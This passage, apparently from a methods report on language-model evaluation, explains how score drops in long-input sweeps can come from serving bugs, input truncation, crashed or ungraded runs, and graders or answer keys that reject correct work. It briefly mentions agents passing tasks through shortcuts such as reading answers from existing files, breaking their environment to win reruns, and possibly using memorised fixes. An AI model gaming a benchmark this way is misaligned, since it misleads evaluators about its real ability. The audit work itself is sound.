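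Chen and colleagues report that the outputs became unstable, and they conclude that the model's effective window is much shorter than its advertised one. They may be right, but the serving software could also have caused the instability. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. The tokens may also have been miscounted, since a limit of 190,000 tokens is only 4% below the advertised window and two tokenizers can easily differ by more than that. Rerunning the test on another engine and recording the exact token counts could distinguish these explanations.

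Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a million-token window, scored 74.50 on the 8,000-token documents and 71.77 on the 256,000-token ones, so neither the length nor the benchmark makes a collapse inevitable. GLM-4.6 lost roughly half of each of the longest documents because of its lower limit, but it scored only 4.5 points less on them than on the 128,000-token documents. Many of the questions concern one passage, and most tasks give partial credit, so blind cutting is probably less damaging here than in BABILong.

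### Faults in engines and servers

Pape and colleagues ran the same weights in their reference implementation and in an engine called Ollama, and found a 16.6-point gap on GSM8K. They traced much of it to two Ollama defaults. Ollama put an extra start-of-text token before every prompt, even when they set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing that token raised the small reasoning model's score by 7.35 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 8.34, but didn't affect Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use a start-of-text token. Ollama also penalised repetition, which probably hurts because a calculation has to reuse the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the small reasoning model's score by 11.67 points.

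Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues aligned the prompts and settings. Many engines save time by reusing stored computations for text they have already processed, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Turning off this reuse in Ollama changed the reasoning model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points, or seven questions. None of these numerical effects consistently raised or lowered scores.

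These tests used short prompts, so they don't show that engines cause cliffs. But a fault that has the same effect at every length can still produce a cliff if the evaluator switches engines or settings partway through a sweep, or if a provider does so without the evaluator knowing.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a routing error that gave users worse answers. The company had separate groups of servers for short and long requests. From 5 August, some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for million-token inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so the error could affect a whole conversation.

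Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short prompts, but different position scaling is one possibility. A context-length sweep through such a service would switch from one group of servers to the other, and a fault in either group could appear as a step in the scores at the length where the switch happens. Misrouting 16% of requests can lower an average score by at most 16 points, even if every affected answer changes from right to wrong, so misrouting alone can't explain a larger drop.

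The postmortem also covers two faults in how the servers chose the next token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes discarded the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A later fault looked like failing memory. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) concerns the company's programming assistant, which normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request. On 26 March the company released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn. The model lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful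 and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. Long sessions are more likely to include an idle hour, so a plot of quality against session length could have suggested a memory limit. The model had not changed, and developers who used it directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

Readers of a published scaling curve often cannot check whether inputs were altered before the model answered. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran models locally but released no code. Only 36% of those papers named the inference engine.

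### Checking what the model received

The best evidence is a log of the exact tokens that entered the model, recorded after the harness and engine have added the template and made any cuts. Commercial providers rarely show these tokens, but they usually report a token count, which Arjmandi stored with every result. If the count stops rising while the documents keep getting longer, something is cutting them.

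As a second check, the evaluator can put one random code word at the start of the input and another at the end, then ask the model to repeat both. A missing word suggests that the input was cut at that end. This test does not detect text removed from the middle, so long inputs need more code words in between. The evaluator should send these prompts separately from the test items to avoid changing the items. Because a model can overlook a word it received, the evaluator should check the token count before concluding that the input was cut.

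The third check is to rerun some of the items on a second engine. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of training runs, used one engine for its smallest local models and another for the larger ones. To see whether this mattered, the researchers sent the same 240 requests to Qwen3.5-9B on both. Both engines gave a readable answer to 227 requests, and their answers matched on 203 of these (89%).

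Comparing answers and scores is better than comparing the full text. When Verma changed only the software that computes attention within a single engine, the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Many such changes leave the final answer the same. Average scores, however, can understate disagreement. Ollama and the reference implementation gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, while their scores differed by 16.6 points.

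The second engine is most informative when the evaluator runs it at input lengths both below and above the point where scores drop. If the two engines' scores are similar at 64,000 tokens but differ sharply at 128,000, at least one engine probably mishandles long inputs. If both scores fall by the same amount, a fault in only one engine is unlikely. But both engines may read the same configuration file, so the evaluator still has to check the position scaling and chat template against the developer's instructions. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is a second provider, and Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own service as a reference.

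## Runs that failed or were never graded

Some runs leave nothing to grade because the provider refuses the request, the connection drops, the machine runs out of memory, or the time limit expires. These failures lower the fraction of runs that are graded. They can also create a misleading sharp drop in scores if they become more common as inputs grow and the harness records each missing result as a zero.

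### Why long runs fail more often

At some input length, a transformer's store of past tokens no longer fits in memory. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) measured this on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. For LLaMA 7B, an older open model, the store took more than 8 gigabytes at 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 the card ran out of memory, and the paper lists "OOM" (out of memory) instead of a number. Qwen2.5-7B, whose attention mechanism shares many of its stored records, needed only 3.5 gigabytes for 64,000 tokens. The length at which memory runs out depends on the size of the card as well as the model's design, and a crash does not show how well the model would have answered.

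Verma first configured the engine to run Qwen3-32B on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, but the engine failed to start because it could not reserve enough memory. The engine estimated that about 12,208 tokens would fit. Verma then lowered the maximum to 30,000 tokens and raised the engine's share of the card's memory to 92%. The model then ran and solved 30 of 30 tracking problems at every length he reports, up to 28,000 tokens.

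If a harness had started the engine separately for each length, with the original memory setting, and scored every failed start as zero, the larger model's curve would have dropped from 30 correct answers at 2,000 tokens to none at 16,000. This false drop would have looked quite believable, because the smaller Qwen3-8B really did fall from 30 to 9 over the same interval.

Long tasks also give random faults more chances to occur. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually by calling tools, and it sends a new request at each step. If every request has an independent 0.5% chance of failing and the harness never retries, a 20-request task will avoid a failed request about 90% of the time, and a 200-request task only about 37%. Retries remove most of this effect, unless the cause of the faults outlasts them.

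Some faults become more common as a single request gets longer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that calls to Claude failed about 11.7% of the time at 9,000 tokens, 35.4% at 20,000 and 59.6% at 35,000. GPT-4.1 completed every call at 20,000 tokens. All three lengths are far below the context window of any recent Claude model, so exceeding the window can't explain the failures. The researchers calculated accuracy from valid calls only. If they had scored failed calls as zero, a model that was right on 90% of valid calls at every length would have scored 79%, 58% and 36%.

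### Zeros and deletions

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. One repository has two scoring routines, so there are 51 in total. Of these, 11 include failures in the score, 31 drop them without a visible count, and 9 log them elsewhere.

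*MANGO Arena* (2026) describes failed calls that were scored as decisions. In its simulated supply chain, each model runs a company and decides how much to order. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to another model, Luna. The software treated each failed call as an order of zero and logged a rule violation, so the failures looked like bad business decisions. Luna's calls had exceeded an account limit of 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once the software stayed within that limit.

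*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports that 30 episodes in the first run counted as failures after the connection to the model broke. Later, when the simulator's vision service went offline, the agent correctly reported the outage, but the grader marked the episode as failed. The researchers now rerun any episode with such a fault, whatever its recorded outcome.

Crashes can make up a large share of the apparent failures in very long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, reports that 141 of the 746 failed trials it examined (19%) crashed before the agent did anything. The researchers excluded those trials from their analysis of agent errors.

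Dropping missing runs is safe only if they resemble the rest, and runs that exceed a time limit usually don't. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles written by people, with a limit of 600 seconds per call. The researchers first calculated accuracy from completed puzzles alone, then reran some of the failures. Adding 26 recovered results lowered Grok 4.7's accuracy from 55.0% to 50.6%, and adding 12 lowered Kimi K3's from 65.0% to 62.9%. These percentages imply that Grok solved only 4 of its 26 recovered puzzles and Kimi 3 of its 12. In a study that varies puzzle difficulty, dropping such runs would make the accuracy curve too flat and could hide a real decline.

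### A grader that ran half the time

The best-documented case of missing grades concerns the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking run from Princeton. Yangze Liu of Shandong University audited it in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, using only HAL's published records. Its TAU-bench Airline benchmark has 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and may change flight reservations in a database. HAL ran the same models in two scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, and Generalist was HAL's general-purpose scaffold.

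Liu compared the two scaffolds on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across the nine models that HAL ran in both, Generalist trailed by 13 points. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose agent is much worse at specialised work than one built for it.

The grader ran only when an episode formally ended, either because the agent called a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or because the simulated customer replied with a stop marker. The Generalist agent usually finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The customer rarely replied with the marker, and without it the episode never formally ended and HAL stored a reward of zero. The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the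 agents had not simply run out of steps.

Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's own environment and applied the benchmark's grading rule, without rerunning any model. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the 13-point gap. The table gives the accuracy of each model that HAL ran in both scaffolds.

| Model | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded | Tool-Calling, all graded |
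|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, though often by only a point or two. Each of its figures is based on 40 to 82 episodes, too few to tell whether such small differences are real.

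Most of the recovered passes came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes such a task if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Tool-Calling had already been getting credit under this rule, while Generalist got zeros for the same behaviour whenever the grader didn't run. Grading every episode makes the comparison fair but doesn't prove that Generalist gave the customer the right information.

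The evidence is firmer for tasks that require a change to the database, because an agent that leaves the database untouched fails them. On those tasks, Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 ungraded episodes that passed once graded, the agent had made the required change, so it had solved the task even though HAL recorded a failure. The per-model figures imply about 77 recovered passes in total, so roughly 54 came from read-only tasks.

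Dropping the ungraded episodes would also have misstated Generalist's accuracy. The published accuracy was 0.30 with 51% of episodes graded, so accuracy among graded episodes was about 0.59. Among ungraded episodes it was about 0.27. Dropping them would therefore have overstated Generalist's accuracy by more than HAL understated it.

The audit compares scaffolds and doesn't vary task length. But in a test that did vary it, the same fault would make scores drop sharply if agents were less likely to end long conversations in the expected way.

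An earlier version of HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard listed o4-mini at high reasoning effort twice, at 56% and 18%. It had columns for accuracy, cost and number of runs, but none for the share of episodes graded. Liu proposes printing that share beside every score, as in "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". An evaluator running a sweep across lengths needs the share at every length.

### Grading old runs again

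Liu found two other errors in HAL's records. The cost column counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 correct. The stored actions also mixed the grader's steps with the agent's. The grader ran the reference solution in the agent's environment to determine the correct final state of the database, and the software added those steps to the agent's list. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 airline records, including 58 that contained a complete correct solution even though the agent had called no tools. Anyone who regrades such a record without first removing the grader's steps may be grading the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

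Regrading saved runs can also go wrong when the grading software has changed. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, using the developers' command for scoring old runs under new code. Some telecom runs used a solo mode, which the command recognised by one agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command didn't recognise them as solo runs. It rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed customer action failed.

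The scores of those four files fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The command warned about each failed call but raised no error, then printed an ordinary-looking score. Another file, recorded with the agent name the command expected, kept its original score, which suggests the name check caused the drops.

Correcting a grader can change the results. An announced fix to τ²-bench's banking grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. A sweep that combines results from two grader versions could therefore show an abrupt change in scores where the version changes, so evaluators should grade every point with the same version.

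Liu reported the HAL problems on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three errors and added notices to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The published scores have not changed. As of 3 November, the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

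### When crashes barely change the score

Scoring a crash as zero does little harm if the run would have failed anyway. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out tasks on the command line. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors.

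Anthropic's setup stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, whereas the official leaderboard allowed brief excesses. Anthropic therefore ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. But the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised success by almost 4. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that gain. The extra memory also let agents use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

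Scores rose by a total of 6 points from the strictest setting to the most generous (p < 0.01). A smaller test on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, used 227 problems with 10 attempts each. Raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points.

These averages are too small to explain a thirty-point drop. But the effect depends on how much memory a task needs, and a sweep over task size could concentrate the tasks that need the most memory at one end. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed allowance and a higher cut-off for each task, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

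### Failures that belong to the model

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue against filtering out incomplete runs. They had nine models, working as agents, each attempt the same 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service. Three language models scored the results from 0 to 10. Of the 1,602 transcripts, 258 (16.1%) were truncated, mostly because the run had filled its context window. Truncated runs averaged 2.18 points, compared with 6.73 for the rest, and no truncated run satisfied a majority of the judges.

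Nemotron 3 Ultra was cut off in 64.6% of its runs and Muse Spark 1.2 in 52.8%, while the top four models were each cut off in 3.9% or fewer. Dropping truncated runs would therefore raise the scores of some of the weakest models most. Window size doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same window as Muse Spark, just over a million tokens, and was never cut off. Muse Spark filled its window faster. About a quarter of its tool calls returned errors, and the judges noted unproductive, repeated tool use in 30.5% of its assessments, compared with 5.1% overall.

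This is strong evidence that the truncation should count in the score, although the scaffold also contributes to it. A scaffold that summarised old steps or discarded failed tool output might have let some of these runs finish. Brueckner and colleagues also filtered their requests, keeping the 178 out of 200 that ran under all nine models. They did this partly because several models refuse certain requests, so the scores provide little information about refusals.

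*K-Bench* and Liu's audit deal with different faults, which is why their advice seems opposite. HAL's agents had finished but the grader failed to run, whereas Muse Spark had not finished, largely because of how it worked. The right way to treat such runs depends on the cause, and on whether the score is meant to describe the model or the whole system that users will rely on.

| What happened | Score for the model | Score for the whole system |
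|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's account hit a rate limit | Rerun | Count it if users would face the same limit |
| The engine could not load the model | Change the settings and rerun | Count it if the service will use those settings |
| The grader never ran | Grade the saved run | Grade the saved run |
| The model filled its window with repeated tool calls | Count as a failure | Count as a failure |
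| The time limit expired | Rerun with more time | Count as a failure, unless the work already passes |

Time limits are the hardest case, since a run can be slow because the model writes a lot or because the provider is busy. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of provider load, but did not measure the effect. A run that times out may also have succeeded. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, graded the state the agent had left when time ran out, and 11.8% of those trials passed.

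*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of server administration, has a workable rule for failed agent runs. If the environment fails before the agent starts, the evaluator tries again without recording a score. Once the agent has started, the run counts, even if it times out or the agent damages its own environment. Otherwise an agent could get another attempt by breaking the machine. The rule is slightly harsh on the model, since a connection can also drop midway through a task for reasons unrelated to the agent.

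Counting Muse Spark's repeated tool calls against the model doesn't make them an architectural limit.

### Worst-case bounds

Sometimes the evaluator can't rerun the missing items or find out why they failed. The honest course is then to report how much they could matter. Let n be the number of attempts, c the number graded correct, and m the number with no result. At worst every missing run would have been wrong, and at best every one would have been right, so accuracy over all n attempts lies between

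c/n and (c + m)/n

The bounds hold regardless of why runs are missing, and they differ by m/n. Runs that failed because of the model's own behaviour are observed failures, so they don't count toward m. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, counts an exhausted budget as a failure and uses the two bounds only for episodes that still can't be scored after a rerun.

For Generalist on HAL, the bounds would have been 0.30 and about 0.79. That range contains the corrected value of 0.43 and is wide enough to show that the published comparison was inconclusive. A much smaller share of results was missing for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing problems could change a score on the full set by at most 4.6 percentage points.

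In a sweep, the evaluator calculates the bounds separately at each length. The invented example below has 100 attempts per length.

| Input length (tokens) | Correct | Missing | Missing runs scored as zero | Missing runs dropped | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 84 | 2 | 84% | 86% | 84% to 86% |
| 64,000 | 66 | 12 | 66% | 75% | 66% to 78% |
| 128,000 | 45 | 40 | 45% | 75% | 45% to 85% |

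Scoring missing runs as zero gives a steep decline, and dropping them gives a small decline followed by a plateau. The bounds imply that accuracy on these items fell by at least 6 points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, since the highest possible value at 64,000 is below the lowest possible value at 32,000. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens the ranges overlap, so the results are compatible with no decline. The bounds account only for missing results and do not include the usual margin of error for a small sample.

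When evaluators compare two conditions, the uncertainty from missing runs in each adds up. A single missing run matters little. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) had one missing run among 720, and trying both possible outcomes for it shifted the estimated effect by 0.42 percentage points.

Rerunning even some of the missing items narrows the range of possible accuracy. After the reruns in *Puzzling-Bench*, Grok 4.7 had 119 correct answers and 20 missing results out of 255 attempts, which puts its accuracy between 46.7% and 54.5%. It had solved about 15% of the puzzles recovered earlier. If it did equally well on the remaining 20, its accuracy would be about 48%, a little below the 50.6% for completed puzzles alone. This estimate assumes the remaining puzzles are no harder than the recovered ones, which is doubtful for puzzles that timed out again.

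## Graders that reject correct answers

Even when a run finishes and its output reaches a working grader, the grader can reject a correct answer. These false rejections create a false cliff only if they become more common along the sweep, and that increase can arise at any stage of grading.

### Finding the answer in the text

Verma stored one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 GSM8K problems and scored the same text with three extractors.

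| Extractor | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the text | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after an answer phrase or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The loosest rule did worst because it often extracted numbers from intermediate arithmetic. Longer answers contain more of these numbers, so a rule like this should make more mistakes as problems grow. On GSM8K, where answers are short, it already scored 36 points below the best rule.

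A grader that takes the last number in a response can also reject correct answers. If a model ends the cup game with "the ball is under cup 3 after 200 swaps", the grader extracts 200 instead of 3. Requiring the model to mark its final answer avoids this error, but the model then has to follow a formatting instruction that may be 100,000 tokens back in a long prompt. It could track the ball correctly at every length and be marked wrong only at the longest ones because it didn't follow the format.

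Extraction faults can also lower some models' scores much more than others'. Hugging Face reports in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* that when it switched the leaderboard to a better checker, Qwen models' math scores more than doubled and DeepSeek models' almost tripled. The DeepSeek models usually put their final answer in a box notation that the old evaluator couldn't read.

### Reading probabilities instead of answers

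On a multiple-choice test, the harness can skip extracting an answer from the model's text and instead choose whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token. Verma compared this method with written answers on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects, using a model his notes record as Qwen3-14B.

Written answers scored 77.20% with no worked examples in the prompt and 75.20% with five. Reading the probabilities of the answer letters after a plain prompt with five examples gave 75.80%. But reading them at the first position after a chat template gave 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With the template, the model's reply did not reliably begin with the answer letter, so the harness was reading probabilities at the wrong position.

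The gap between the faulty method and written answers was 56 points on the Qwen model, 12.6 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B. Verma did not establish why the gaps differ so much, so there is no standard correction. A fault like this would normally lower a whole curve, but it could produce a cliff if longer prompts made the model more likely to open with a sentence instead of a letter.

Even reasonable scoring methods can give different results. Biderman and colleagues scored models on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, Mixtral-8x7B got 56.7% and Falcon-7B got 40.2%. When they listed the options in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters, Mixtral rose to 81.3% and Falcon fell to 25.9%. The gap between the models grew from 16.5 points to 55.4.

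### Equal answers that fail to match

After extraction, the harness usually converts the answer and the key to a standard form, so that "10" matches "10.0". In a well-known case from 2023, this step failed on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face had added DROP, a test in which models count, sort or calculate using facts in a paragraph, and most models scored below 10 out of 100.

Hugging Face's account of the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, describes two faults. The number conversion skipped any number followed by a line break, so a correct "10" stayed "10" and did not match the answer key, where it had become "10.0". The harness also stopped every output at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 to 12, so no model got any decimal answer right.

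Ending generation at a full stop caused a second problem. Better models copied the format of the examples in the prompt, so after answering they started a new line and invented the next passage until they reached a full stop. The metric penalised the extra words, so some strong models scored lower than weaker ones.

In Hugging Face's discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user reported the line-break problem, and a maintainer confirmed on 30 November that there were other problems. The team cut the stored outputs at the first line break and scored them again, and the results agreed well with other benchmarks. But regrading could not restore missing decimals, and a proper repair meant rerunning more than half the examples, so the team removed DROP instead. The same loss of decimals would have made scores decline steadily in a sweep where larger problems more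 often have decimal answers.

Rule-based checkers still reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders used in training, reports that on mathematics these checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but accept only 86% to 93% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

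Answers to harder problems tend to have more valid written forms. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is ten whole numbers. A model listed all ten, but in two groups joined by "and", and two of the three rule-based checkers rejected the answer. The false rejection rate could therefore easily rise as an evaluation moves from arithmetic to olympiad problems.

*StudyBench* (2026) shows how large the effect can be on difficult material. Its grading rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, or 11%. A language model then judged the rejected answers and accepted another 1,753, which raised the score to 37%. The researchers treated the model's judgments as correct, and by that standard the rules had accepted only 30% of the correct answers. The model's own mistakes therefore affect that figure.

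### Wrong answer keys

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for wrong answer keys in MMLU by running 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could resolve, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other experts preferred a different option.

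An earlier expert review had already found 34 of the 63 errors. It had also corrected 51 keys that the 12 models did not unanimously disagree with, so checking only the keys that all 12 models disagreed with would have missed 60% of the 85 errors known before the study.

Wrong answer keys probably have little effect on average accuracy but a large effect on accuracy for the hardest questions. The 114 known errors affect about 2% of all questions, but at least 91% of the 69 disputed questions and only about 1% of the rest. If an evaluator sorts questions by how many models miss them and plots accuracy against that measure of difficulty, the wrong keys will be concentrated in the hardest group, where even a perfect model would score badly.

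Keys may also get worse as questions get harder, because the person writing the key has more chances to make a mistake. Quality varies by subject too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, including unclear wording, but finds errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. Synthetic tests such as the cup game are safer because a program calculates each key, although a program can also generate unsolvable items, as happened with some river-crossing puzzles.

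An audit can also report answer-key errors that don't exist. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) checked for exam questions that appeared more than once with different keys. Comparing the answer letters produced 322 conflicts in one dataset, but the exams had printed the options in different orders. Only one conflict remained after a comparison of the answer text.

### Tests that demand more than the task

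Programming tasks are usually graded with hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a bug report from an open-source project, then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. A correct solution can fail if those tests check for something that wasn't in the report.

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown. It audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so any solution that gives the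 function a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three issues, but the task describes only one.

If a share b of the items can't be passed and a model's accuracy on the sound items is a, its score is

S = (1 − b) a

and no model can score above 1 − b. The faulty problems OpenAI found make up about 16.4% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling at 83.6%. A rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then mean that accuracy on sound problems went from about 90% to 97%, so models had eliminated more than two-thirds of their remaining failures. On the published chart this looks like progress running out.

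The real limit is less strict. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case the model's reasoning drew on its memory of the project's release notes. Some of the recent gains may therefore reflect memorised fixes, and the 97% figure is probably too high.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged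 task and together identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the estimate excludes any broken tasks among them.

Some of the broken tasks can still be passed. The best model scored 80.3%, so at most 19.7% of all tasks can be impossible to pass, and it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One of OpenAI's categories is tests that check too little, which let incomplete solutions through. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, counted only unsolvable tasks and put them at 15% to 24%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate scores on the sound ones.

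Overly strict tests probably reject a larger share of correct solutions on larger programming tasks. These tasks involve more functions and more tests, and a solution usually has to pass every test, so one unreasonable test is enough to reject it. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified and a larger known share of faulty tasks, but the comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI examined the two benchmarks differently.

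### CORE-Bench: a new scaffold and corrected grading

In CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on the HAL leaderboard, an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and must rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% within about a week, for two separate reasons. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

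| Scaffold | Grading | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold | Automatic | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% | 42 of 44 |

Changing the scaffold added 36 points. Nicholas Carlini, who had run the model in Claude Code, had also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which Sayash Kapoor of the HAL team posted on 3 December 2025, explains why. The benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and used the variation between runs to set how far an answer could differ from theirs. Where the three runs gave identical results, the allowance was zero, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other tasks were ambiguous. The HAL team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed one whose dataset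 was no longer online. These corrections added the other 18 points.

When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to expose these faults. False rejections lower a strong model's score more because more of its answers are correct. An evaluator who checks a grader on weak models may therefore miss errors that later lower the scores of strong ones.

The 95% is probably a little generous, because the corrections dealt only with rejected answers and so could only raise the score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined passes as well as failures. It found errors in 15 tasks, and in 20 tasks it found shortcuts that an agent could use to pass, such as reading the answer from an existing file. On the paper's corrected version of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent.

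The gap between the scaffolds shrank from 36 points to 8, a difference of three tasks, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Corrected grading may not be the main reason, because the new version includes ten new tasks and the runs took place months later. But part of the original gap could have come from faulty tasks that CORE-Agent handled especially badly.

### Model judges

*Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four groups by difficulty and found that language models acting as judges rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, while their ability to spot wrong answers showed no consistent trend. With such judges, a model that was equally accurate at every difficulty level would appear to get worse on harder problems.

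The judges in that study often worked out their own answer to compare with the one they were grading, and on hard problems 39.1% of false rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own answer. A judge that is given the correct answer avoids this error but can still be too strict if the question allows several answers. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) removed the options from multiple-choice medical questions and used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare free-text answers with the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of the drop is probably a real decline in performance, since models could no longer work by elimination. But a question written for four options can have other defensible answers once the options are removed, and a judge that is given only one key may reject them.

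### How false acceptance hides a decline

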